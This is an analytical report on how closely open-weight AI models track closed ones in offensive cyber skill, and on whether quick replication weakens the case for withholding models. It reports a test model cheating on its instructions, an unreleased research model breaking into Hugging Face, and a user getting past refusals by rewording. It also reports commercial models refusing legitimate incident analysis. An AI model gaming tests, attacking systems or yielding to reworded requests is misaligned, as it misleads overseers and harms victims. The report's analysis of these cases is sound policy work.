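The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It describes two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, such as breaking weak encryption or finding out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen of the tasks are suitable for a technical person with little security experience, and eight need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts per task.

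The other kind is a simulated attack on a company network. In "The Last Ones", the network has about 20 machines, and an attacker must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

| Open-weight model | Comparable closed models on the short tasks | Result on the simulated network |
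|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI summarises this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its unpublished tests of open models from January to September 2025. It gives less weight to the simulated networks because it has only a few. It also can't tell why a model stalls on one. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped, either because the next step was too hard or because it lost track of a long task.

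Open models were also much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI calculated these figures from the developers' advertised prices, and actual costs vary by provider. One full attempt on the simulated network cost roughly $85 with Opus, enough to pay for about 70 attempts with V4-Pro. The extra attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds, rather than always getting stuck on the same step.

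CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found it on par with Opus 4.6 in cyber skill, so two government bodies agree on a lag of about four months. Overall, it was closer to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. A four-month lag could still mean a large gap in skill, because closed models had just improved sharply. In CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to build attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent, GPT-5.5 40.7 percent and Mythos Preview 57.2 percent. AISI therefore warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

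### GLM-5.3 catches up in part

The next open model from Z.ai provided a test of that. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2, and held back the weights for a planned two weeks. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the two versions share the same base model, and post-training accounts for every improvement. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The card gives these results:

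| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Share of the gap to Fable 5 that GLM-5.3 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% | All |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% | 56% |
| ExploitGym, 6-hour limit (869 tasks) | 39 solved | 130 solved | 247 solved | 293 solved | 44% |

The closed Anthropic model in Z.ai's table is Fable 5, which Anthropic sold to the public, not Mythos 5. Z.ai labels Fable 5's results "w/ fallback", which probably means that another model took over when Anthropic's safeguards stopped Fable 5 from answering. If so, the table may understate what Fable 5 could do without the safeguards.

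GLM-5.3's first place on CyberGym means little. *CyberGym* describes a test built from 1,507 real flaws in 188 software projects. The model receives the code and a description of each flaw, so it only has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. With that many tasks, the sampling error on a score of 84.5 percent is about 0.9 points, so a lead of 0.7 points could be due to chance.

Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, meaning that the best models already score about as high as the test allows. About 5 percent of the descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw. The instructions also don't make clear that only the described flaw counts, so a model can crash the program another way and get no credit. If any crash counted, the leading models would succeed more than 95 percent of the time. A weaker model can catch up on a test like this while the stronger ones have no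 room to improve their scores.

Scores can still rise on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can turn each of 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into an attack. The model gets credit for up to 16 capabilities, from reproducing a crash to running arbitrary code on the target. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score but remained over 20 points behind both leading closed models. Z.ai's scoring appears fair, since its figures for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are within a percentage point of those from the British and American government testers.

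Post-training alone therefore closed about half the gap on the harder tests in roughly two months. This supports Millidge's view that outsiders can copy much of the skill with good practice tasks, but it doesn't settle how Anthropic produced Mythos. In the card, Z.ai calls the improvement "emergent" and says cyber skill grew faster than it expected as it scaled up post-training, which is closer to Anthropic's explanation. Z.ai also started from a strong base, since it had pre-trained its earlier GLM-5 on 27 trillion tokens (Zeng, Lv and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5*), which few groups could have paid for.

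### What outside tests of GLM-5.3 found

On 29 September, Anthropic published its own tests. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives the figures. On the ExploitBench flaws, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. The success rates are 12.2 and 13.7 percent. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.122\times0.878}{410}+\frac{0.137\times0.863}{410}}\approx 0.023$$

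or 2.3 percentage points, so the difference of 1.5 points could easily be chance. In a second test, on 100 tasks from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program's execution in 4 percent and Mythos Preview in 6 percent. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never managed it.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the result also suits Anthropic's argument that restricting Mythos gave defenders a head start. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) makes that argument explicitly. But Anthropic had little commercial reason to say that a free model nearly matched its own restricted one. The paper also reports that CAISI, in an assessment on 17 September, rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

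If GLM-5.3 did match Mythos Preview at building attacks, the lag was a little under five months, from 7 April to the end of August. GLM-5.3 had still not caught up with the best closed models of its time, since Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored better.

Epoch AI's estimate is longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October that GLM-5.3 scored where the leading closed models had been six to seven months earlier on an index of many cyber tests. The starting date again matters, because six to seven months before mid-October is March or April, around when Mythos Preview appeared, while the same period before GLM-5.3's release is January or February, before Mythos Preview. An index that covers many skills can also show a model as further behind than a test of the one skill it practised most.

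Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber skills, found that GLM-5.3 completed some multi-stage attacks but broke its instructions in separate tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Z.ai had taken some precautions against cheating in its own tests, such as blocking most websites and removing records that might contain the answer.

Epoch AI also tested GLM-5.3 on current software. Mozilla publishes security fixes for Firefox before the updated browser reaches users, and an attacker can study a fix to work out what was wrong. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could do this and build working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Because GLM-5.3 could use the fixes to locate the flaws, the experiment is evidence of skill at building attacks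 but not at finding flaws. It does show that the benchmark results carry over to widely used software.

### Kimi K3 and the choice of finish line

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows that a model can lag by different amounts in different areas. By Raschka's general index, it was only 95 days behind when its weights came out in July. It did worse in cybersecurity, scoring 32 percent on ExploitBench in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

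On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of ten attempts. The two most capable closed models that AISI and CAISI had tested did so in six and seven of ten.

Whether Kimi K3 had caught up depends on whether one successful attempt is enough, as it can be for an attacker. If each attempt really has a one-in-ten chance, the chance of at least one success in 22 attempts is

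$$1-0.9^{22}\approx 0.90$$

One success is too few to estimate that chance well, and it could easily be 2 percent or 30 percent. The simulated network also has no defenders and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms. In a real company, the first few failed attempts might alert somebody.

Irregular's tests of Kimi K3 also give an ambiguous measure of the lag. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on its CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, closed models began solving tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 later became the first open-weight model Irregular had seen solve one. Measured by first success, the lag was well under a year. But Mythos Preview was completing 29 percent of runs on that benchmark in the spring. On a harder set, which requires finding new flaws in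 real software, Kimi K3 had no confirmed successes. Irregular thinks the remaining gap has less to do with knowledge of security than with staying organised over a long task and recovering from setbacks.

### Is the lag getting shorter?

The evidence is mixed on whether the lag is shrinking or growing. AISI found that the lag in cyber capabilities shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. In the comparison of public and private benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

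Part of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things. AISI measured one speciality, using two new open models. Epoch AI compared an average over nearly three years with one over five months, and a single strong release can move a five-month average substantially. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day gap suggests that open models had come unusually close by November 2026, but that figure comes from one index on the most favourable day. Planning around either a steady narrowing or a steady widening of the gap would be a mistake.

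The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, a task few developers are likely to have trained for specifically.

The faster closed models improve, the further behind in skill a given lag leaves open models. If closed models improve by r points a month and the lag is L months, open models are about r × L points behind. If the rate of progress doubled while the lag stayed at four months, the difference in skill would double too. A lag of a few months therefore meant a smaller difference in 2024 than it did after the jump in attack skill in April 2026.

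### Large firms set the lag

Companies built all the open-weight models in these comparisons. Z.ai is small next to Amazon or Meta, but it had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a stock-market value of about $65 billion in July 2026, according to CAISI. A published lag also describes only the fastest developer. If developer i takes Lᵢ days to match a closed model, the lag is

$$L=\min(L_1, L_2, \ldots, L_n)$$

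and tells us little about the others. Even Amazon was 175 days behind with Ergo, 111 more than Moonshot with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Volunteers or a university laboratory have no reason to expect Moonshot's speed.

Pre-training is the main obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. If a high-end chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that is

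$$\frac{9.7\times10^{24}}{4\times10^{14}\times3{,}600}\approx 6.7\text{ million GPU-hours}$$

At $2 an hour, the final run alone would cost about $13 million, sixteen times the estimate for OpenDDE.

Small groups can skip that work once a company publishes its weights, but they still have to run the model. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights. Stored at one byte each, they fill 753 gigabytes, so holding them takes ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the model needs more memory while running. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would need 35 such chips for its weights alone. Many people can afford to rent these machines for a day, but almost nobody has them at home. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the leading closed models after a year or less. People who want to run everything privately at home can therefore expect a longer lag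 than the headline figures.

Small groups can also post-train a published model. GLM-5.3 suggests how much this can add, though Z.ai had its own staff, training environments and compute. Few outsiders seem to have tried it with GLM-5.3 so far. The model's Hugging Face page lists about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 versions compressed to use less memory, but only three versions with further training. These figures exclude versions that people haven't published.

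Lags in cybersecurity are a poor guide to fields where fewer firms release open-weight models. Models get better at attacking software partly because many companies are competing to sell coding assistants. Drug design and voice cloning don't benefit from that competition in the same way. After 143 days, OpenDDE was still well short of IsoDDE's reported results on drug molecules, and Meta's Voicebox went 16 months without a comparable open-weight model.

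## Does replication make withholding a model pointless?

On Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at building attacks less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. If copies arrive that quickly, it is tempting to conclude that developers might as well publish the originals. The argument runs like this:

1. Other groups will soon have an equivalent model.
2. Releasing the original will therefore add little harm.
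3. Withholding it in the meantime makes life harder for defenders and researchers.
4. So the developer should release it.

People argued this way about GPT-2 in 2019. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, traced much of that debate to computer security, where researchers usually publish a software flaw after giving its maker a short time to fix it. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped copy GPT-2, told them that this delay is often only about a month. A software company can write a fix in weeks and send it to everyone over the internet, but nobody can do the same for people's habit of trusting a familiar voice on the phone. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make people less secure in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. The comparison with computer security suits Mythos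 better than it suited GPT-2, because the flaws Mythos finds are in software and can usually be repaired.

### Will others soon have an equivalent?

For attacks on software, forecasters correctly expected a copy within months. In April 2026, *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, estimated that China could have a model at Mythos's level by November or sooner. In June, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading ones, according to Figueiredo (2026). GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August. Expecting a copy that soon is less reliable in fields with fewer competitors, such as drug design.

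Whether a copy is equivalent to the original depends on the intended use. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses the term "adequate substitute" for a system good enough for a particular capability over the period that matters. A model can be an adequate substitute for finding flaws but not for breaking into a network unaided. Tom Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He concedes, however, that Kimi 2.5, his main example of an open model closing the gap, was worse than the closed models at finding and exploiting flaws. Aspen Digital quotes the security company XBOW as saying that GLM-5.2 was not the next Mythos, but would have been had it come out six months earlier.

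A rival may also have to match more than the weights. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, describes today's models as "complex systems that entail far more than just weights", and suspects that Mythos also relies on new tools and infrastructure.

An open model that replicates some of a closed model's abilities weakens the case for withholding the closed model, but only for the tasks the open model can do. Last year's open models may already give someone all the help they need to break into poorly defended companies, while someone attacking an up-to-date browser may still need a more capable model than any that is openly available.

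Shevlane and Dafoe have a different objection to the claim that others will publish anyway. They think researchers should leave it out of the decision and ask what they would want the whole field to do. Suppose five companies have each trained the same dangerous model. Each reasons that its own release adds no harm because the other four will publish, so all five publish and together cause all the harm.

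This is good advice for anyone writing a norm. It is less persuasive to a developer who knows that a particular rival will publish next month regardless, because holding back would then change very little. The disagreement is about whether one developer's restraint influences others. OpenAI's restraint with GPT-2 seems to have influenced several groups, but not the two students who published their replication. A company with commercial reasons to release a model also has a motive to believe that its rivals are about to release one.

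### Does announcing a result speed up copying?

Developers can help people copy a model even while withholding its weights. Rivals learn from an announcement that the work can succeed, and any published scores give them a target, as Isomorphic's did for Aureka. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a publication without code or practical tools often prompts further work that makes the idea easier to use.

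Different disclosures help different people. A research idea is most useful to people who are skilled enough to build on it but wouldn't have thought of it themselves. Code helps those who couldn't have written it, and weights help those who couldn't have paid for the training. An announcement alone therefore mostly speeds up well-equipped laboratories. It helps everyone else only if one of those laboratories publishes its copy.

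Restricting a model may also increase demand for copies. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a 2026 letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that recent limits imposed by Anthropic and the US government are speeding up efforts by businesses and countries to secure AI that nobody can take away from them. This is plausible but hard to measure, because nobody can observe how quickly Z.ai would have improved its model's attack skills if it had not known about Mythos.

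Keeping quiet also has a drawback, because defenders may need the warning. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a warning helps only if defenders do not already know about the danger. Security staff knew in early 2026 that AI could find flaws, but few probably expected a model that built working attacks so often. Anthropic could hardly have recruited 50 organisations to Glasswing without the news leaking, so it probably never had the option of giving defenders a secret head start.

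### How much harm does a release add?

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard method for estimating marginal risk. The analyst names a threat and the people who would carry it out, then describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The analyst then gives evidence of the risk that open models add, judges how easily new defences could deal with it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found that six skipped or only partly covered some of them.

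They also examined two misuses of open models. The added risk was considerable for sexual images made without consent, because users could tailor the models to a particular person and run them on a phone or laptop. It was low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for that and defenders could use the same models to find and fix the flaws first.

Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate for software flaws assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools, that they would spend money on using them, and that improvements in models would not shift the advantage sharply towards attackers. Anthropic restricted Mythos partly to give defenders that better access. Publishing the weights would have made the first assumption false, so the estimate can't be a reason to publish them.

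The answer also depends on whether people can already use the closed model. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, and Uren describes a case that shows why. A young man in Addis Ababa with limited skills used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models that he had permission to test the targets. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got round the objections by rewording. An open model of similar ability would have added little to what he could do, apart from removing the risk of losing his account. An open equivalent of Mythos would have added more in April 2026, because he had no way to get Mythos itself.

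Kapoor and colleagues say their method is not a complete rule for deciding whether to release a model. It does not weigh the added risk against the benefits or consider the downsides of withholding the model, and it covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

### People who would never build a replica

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use a piece of knowledge but can't discover it themselves. They say a release makes the least difference to the most capable attackers, such as an intelligence agency that could train its own model, yet claims that a release adds little harm usually rest on these attackers. Releasing finished weights extends the zone to people with very little skill or money.

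*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the safety organisation Concordia AI with Z.ai, divides potential misusers into four groups. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools and published tricks for getting past safeguards. Skilled developers can retrain a model on one machine, professional teams can rework it thoroughly, and a few actors have resources comparable to the original developer's. Tse and colleagues argue that the links between these groups matter more than any one group. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download.

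Ordinary criminals would gain almost as much from a copy that Z.ai publishes as from the original, but nothing from a copy that a government keeps secret.

The cost of hardware keeps some of these people out for a time, and Tse and colleagues think misuse of the very largest open models is mainly a concern with well-resourced groups. But other companies sell access to open models they run, so users don't need to own the hardware. Those companies can refuse customers, which restores a little of the control that publication gives up.

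### A baseline that keeps moving

Marginal risk has another weakness, which appears when people apply it to one release after another. Every release raises the level of risk against which people judge the next. Suppose each of ten releases increases the yearly chance of a serious attack by a tenth of what it was before. Each increase looks tolerable, but together they give

$$1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$$

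times the original risk. Someone who compared the tenth model with the world before the first would have seen an increase of about 160 percent, and might well have objected.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" problem. It recommends that companies or regulators set a fixed limit on the risk they will tolerate, then compare each release with that limit. Tse and colleagues likewise want developers to review periodically whether the accumulated risk has become too high.

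Once other developers' models have pushed the total over the fixed limit, one more company's restraint won't bring it back down. The limit is therefore a better guide for a government, which can act on the total, than for a single developer late in the sequence. Better defences can reduce the total, though, and make room for later releases.

### What does withholding cost?

Withholding a model hurts defenders who don't get access to it. IAPS noted in April that Glasswing's members were mainly large technology companies. They did not appear to include the main manufacturers of industrial control systems, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric, whose products run power grids and water plants. Volunteers who maintain open-source software could rarely afford Mythos even if they were eligible, since it cost about five times as much to run as Opus 4.6. Withholding the weights also limits research.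 Kapoor and colleagues point out that some work on how models reason and how to make them safe requires the weights, and that developers' safety filters can block legitimate experiments on hosted models.

In July 2026, for example, an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. OpenAI later found that one of its own unreleased research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible for the attack.

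Commey cautions that nobody ran a controlled comparison of the models in this incident. The incident is a good argument for having some capable open model available, but the one Hugging Face used was already public and well below the best closed models. It is therefore much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic should have published Mythos. Commey suggests two remedies that don't require publication. Approved responders could keep a vetted model on their own machines, or a provider could offer an emergency mode to organisations under attack, with every request logged and reviewed.

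Supporters of open weights have a broader worry about dependence on a few companies. In an open letter organised by Microsoft and dated 24 July 2026, 235 companies argued that closed models are not inherently safe because they "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" (quoted in Willison (2026), *Open letters about AI development*). Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in open models because they sell chips or cloud services to people who run them, but the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face is some evidence for their point. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert adds that a backlash against open models could leave defenders less prepared.

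These drawbacks of withholding are in some tension with the claim that everyone will soon have an equivalent. If a good substitute is only months away, defenders will get it too, and withholding the original delays them only by those months. The argument works only if attackers get substitutes sooner than defenders do. That is possible, since criminals can use stolen accounts and resellers while a hospital has to go through its lawyers and purchasing department, but it needs separate evidence.

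### Publication is permanent

Even if releasing a model seems likely to do little harm and withholding it seems to have real drawbacks, a developer might still prefer to wait, because it can't take back the weights once it has released them.

Suppose there is a chance p that a release would turn out to do net harm K, and that waiting six months would cost c in lost benefits but reveal whether it would. If the developer then publishes only when the model proves safe, waiting is better when

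$$pK > (1-p)\,c$$

With p at 10 percent, K therefore has to be more than nine times c. This is quite likely for a model that could help with a serious cyberattack, but rather unlikely for one that predicts the effects of mutations. A published replica lowers K because most of the harm will then happen anyway. This is the sound part of the case for release. Waiting is also pointless if the developer learns nothing during the six months.

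### What are a few months worth?

Delay has some value even if nobody prepares, because it prevents the harm a dangerous tool would have done in the meantime. Most defenders of delay also hope that people will use the time to prepare. The policy researcher Helen Toner gives the fullest account of how to do this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

Toner observes that training the best model of the day costs more each year, while reproducing any fixed level of skill gets cheaper. Governments might be able to track the few organisations that can afford to train the best models, but permanently keeping one dangerous skill from terrorists would mean policing ever smaller amounts of computing. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and everyone with a large plot of land is a suspect.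 The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* also contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, for which controls were extremely costly but enforceable to a degree because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

Toner therefore gives up on permanent restriction but still supports delay. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between knowing what attackers will soon be able to do and their being able to do it. Earlier forecasts of dangerous skills and modest delays in open release both lengthen this buffer. During that time, governments could help operators of power and water systems improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpile protective equipment. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, likewise argue that controlling the spread of models becomes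 less feasible as more developers can build them, and that societies should also reduce the harm from those that do spread.

AISI, which has measured the lag between closed and open models, describes it as "preparation time", in which defenders with the best closed systems can act before others get similar skills without the safeguards. Uren concludes from the same narrowing gap that governments should put less effort into safeguards and export bans and more into tightening security.

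Uren and AISI disagree less than the word "moot" suggests, since Uren mainly recommends doing what AISI wants the time for. He doesn't call on Anthropic to publish Mythos, but he doubts that restricting it still achieves anything. That was premature in June 2026, when no open model had yet matched Mythos at building attacks and about two months of the defenders' lead remained. His view fits September better, at least for groups that could afford the machines to run GLM-5.3. That is still some way from the world he wants governments to plan for, in which everyone has such a model on a desktop computer.

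In five months, many organisations that run industrial systems would get through only one or two rounds of security fixes. IAPS cites a survey of 150 such organisations, in which only 15 percent installed fixes at least monthly and most sectors did so quarterly or less often. Meanwhile, the average time from the disclosure of a flaw to a working attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. Attackers can also learn where to look from the announcement of a fix, so a rush of discoveries could leave slow organisations worse off for a while.

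The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete research on how well measures to build society's resilience protect against AI risks, so there is little evidence that preparation works. Toner accepts that buffers might be too short if AI advances very quickly or if the necessary changes prove too hard. For some harms, there is not much to prepare. For example, no software update protects a person from fake sexual images, so delay mainly postpones that abuse.

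### Commey's model of who is delayed

Commey turns the dispute into a calculation by tracking three groups separately: skilled attackers, unskilled attackers and the many scattered defenders. While the original stays closed, skilled attackers and defenders each look for an adequate substitute. They might build one, steal one, distil one or download a competitor's. Commey assumes that a group which still lacks a substitute always has the same chance of getting one in the next month. If the rate is λ a year, the chance that the group has a substitute by time t is

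$$1-e^{-\lambda t}$$

Releasing the original raises that chance to 1. The release therefore adds the difference, which is

$$1-(1-e^{-\lambda t})=e^{-\lambda t}$$

For illustration, Commey sets the rate at 0.95 a year for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. Unskilled attackers have a rate near zero because they would hardly ever obtain a substitute themselves. The table shows how much of the capability a release adds for each group, where 1 is the whole of it:

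| Time since the decision | Skilled attackers | Defenders | Unskilled attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.62 | 0.70 | About 1 |
| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.50 | About 1 |
| 2 years | 0.15 | 0.25 | About 1 |

On these figures, a release helps defenders somewhat more than it helps skilled attackers, because the defenders would otherwise have waited longer. This is the strongest form of the case against withholding. But unskilled attackers gain the most, and people who cite replication as a reason to release a model tend to leave them out.

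The comparison between defenders and skilled attackers is also sensitive to its assumptions, one of which is that the model is equally useful to both. Elsewhere in the paper, Commey's starting values make it slightly more useful to attackers, at 1.10 against 0.95. With those values, attackers get 0.68 after six months and defenders get 0.67, which reverses the order, and defenders come out ahead only after about seven months. (This leaves out the extra protection that Commey expects when many independent defenders take part.) The result also depends on who finds substitutes faster. If defenders do, with rates of 1.5 for defenders and 0.2 for attackers, a release adds 3.7 times as much for attackers as for defenders after one year.

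### Will defenders be ready in time?

Commey also works out when a defender-first window succeeds. Selected defenders get the model at once, but it protects nobody until they have used it, for instance by finding flaws and installing the fixes. They must finish before attackers obtain a substitute and before a public release closes the window.

Let m be the rate at which defenders deploy their protection, s the rate at which skilled attackers find a substitute, and w the length of the window in years. The chance that defenders finish at about time t is proportional to me^(−mt), and the chance that attackers still have nothing by then is e^(−st). Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window gives

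$$\int_0^w m e^{-mt}e^{-st}\,dt=\frac{m}{m+s}\left(1-e^{-(m+s)w}\right)$$

Suppose defenders need three months on average, so that m = 4, and the window lasts six months, so that w = 0.5. If attackers need six months on average (s = 2), then

$$\frac{4}{6}\left(1-e^{-3}\right)\approx 0.63$$

If they need only three months (s = 4), then

$$\frac{4}{8}\left(1-e^{-4}\right)\approx 0.49$$

An announcement that doubled the speed of copying would thus reduce the accompanying defender programme's chance of success from 63 to 49 percent. That makes the window less valuable, but far from pointless.

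Extending the window hardly helps when attackers are fast. With s = 4, extending it to a year raises the chance from 49 to just under 50 percent, because attackers have usually found a substitute before the extra months begin. Making defenders twice as fast raises the chance to about two-thirds. A developer worried about replicas would do better to pay for engineers who install fixes than to extend the restriction.

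The formula describes one typical deployment, but society has many. If 63 percent of hospitals are ready in time, attackers can still choose to target the other 37 percent.

### Why the model ranks no policy best

Several of Commey's assumptions fit replication poorly. Commey assumes a constant rate, so attackers who still lack a substitute are as likely to find one in the first month as in any later month. At s = 2, they would have a 15 percent chance of finding one within a month of the announcement, which seems high for a model that took a large laboratory years of work. Commey also treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, which leaves out partly adequate copies such as OpenDDE.

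The assumption that each group finds its substitute independently is a bigger problem. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, every group with access to suitable machines could get it the same day. After such a release, the rate for unskilled attackers is no longer near zero, and publishing the original adds much less than the 1 in the table. Commey acknowledges that the model leaves out shocks that affect every group at once.

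Commey compares four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by public release, immediate open weights with safeguards, and immediate open weights with almost none. Commey also counts the benefits of access, the harm from unskilled misuse and a one-off penalty for releasing weights that nobody can recall. Faster copying by skilled attackers always strengthens the case for open release over controlled access, but if the harm from unskilled misuse or the penalty is large enough, controlled access remains better however fast they copy the model. Even if a hostile state already has an equal model, release is better only when the gains to defenders and other users outweigh that harm and the penalty.

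Commey ran the comparison for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window, then release | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access was best in 7.7 percent of cases with narrow ranges and 32.3 percent with wide ones. It did well when unskilled misuse was severe and skilled attackers were slow to find substitutes. Safeguarded open weights did well when many independent defenders could turn access into protection. In Commey's model, safeguards can be worth having even though skilled attackers remove them, because they still deter some casual misusers.

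Choosing between the policies for an actual model would require figures nobody has. Commey lists six, including how long skilled attackers and ordinary defenders take to get a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how many people would attack only if the weights were public. Estimates of the lag between open and closed models can't supply these figures, because they give the date a comparable model appeared, which may be well before a particular criminal can use it or a particular hospital has installed its fixes.

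## How do developers and governments take replicas into account?

Nobody has the figures needed to use Commey's model, but developers still have to decide whether to release their AI models. Many have written frontier safety policies that set out how they will decide. These policies became common after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes them as sets of if-then commitments, in which the company applies certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous skill. The policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta also explain how each company takes other developers' models into account.

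### When a rival releases a comparable model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit clause on other developers' releases. The framework defines "High" and "Critical" levels of capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. OpenAI normally requires strong safeguards before it deploys a model at the High level. But if another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may change its own requirements for that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it.

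The requirement to stay more protective constrains OpenAI more when a rival offers a hosted service than when it publishes weights. Suppose OpenAI decided that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which can build working attacks on recent versions of Firefox, had reached the High level. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 can train its safeguards away, so almost any filter on a hosted OpenAI model would be more protective. The main limit on OpenAI would then be its own judgement of the overall risk, which would have to account for people who can use a website but can't run a model with 753 billion weights. The clause would be a poor justification for publishing the weights of an equally capable model, though, because OpenAI's safeguards would then be as easy to remove as Z.ai's.

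Google allows itself similar freedom with fewer conditions. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), when a model becomes capable enough that it could contribute to serious misuse, the company considers other public models when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If those are "similarly capable and have few mitigations", Google considers the risk added by its own release "likely low". The clause does not require Google to disclose that it relied on this comparison, or to stay more protective than the developers of those models.

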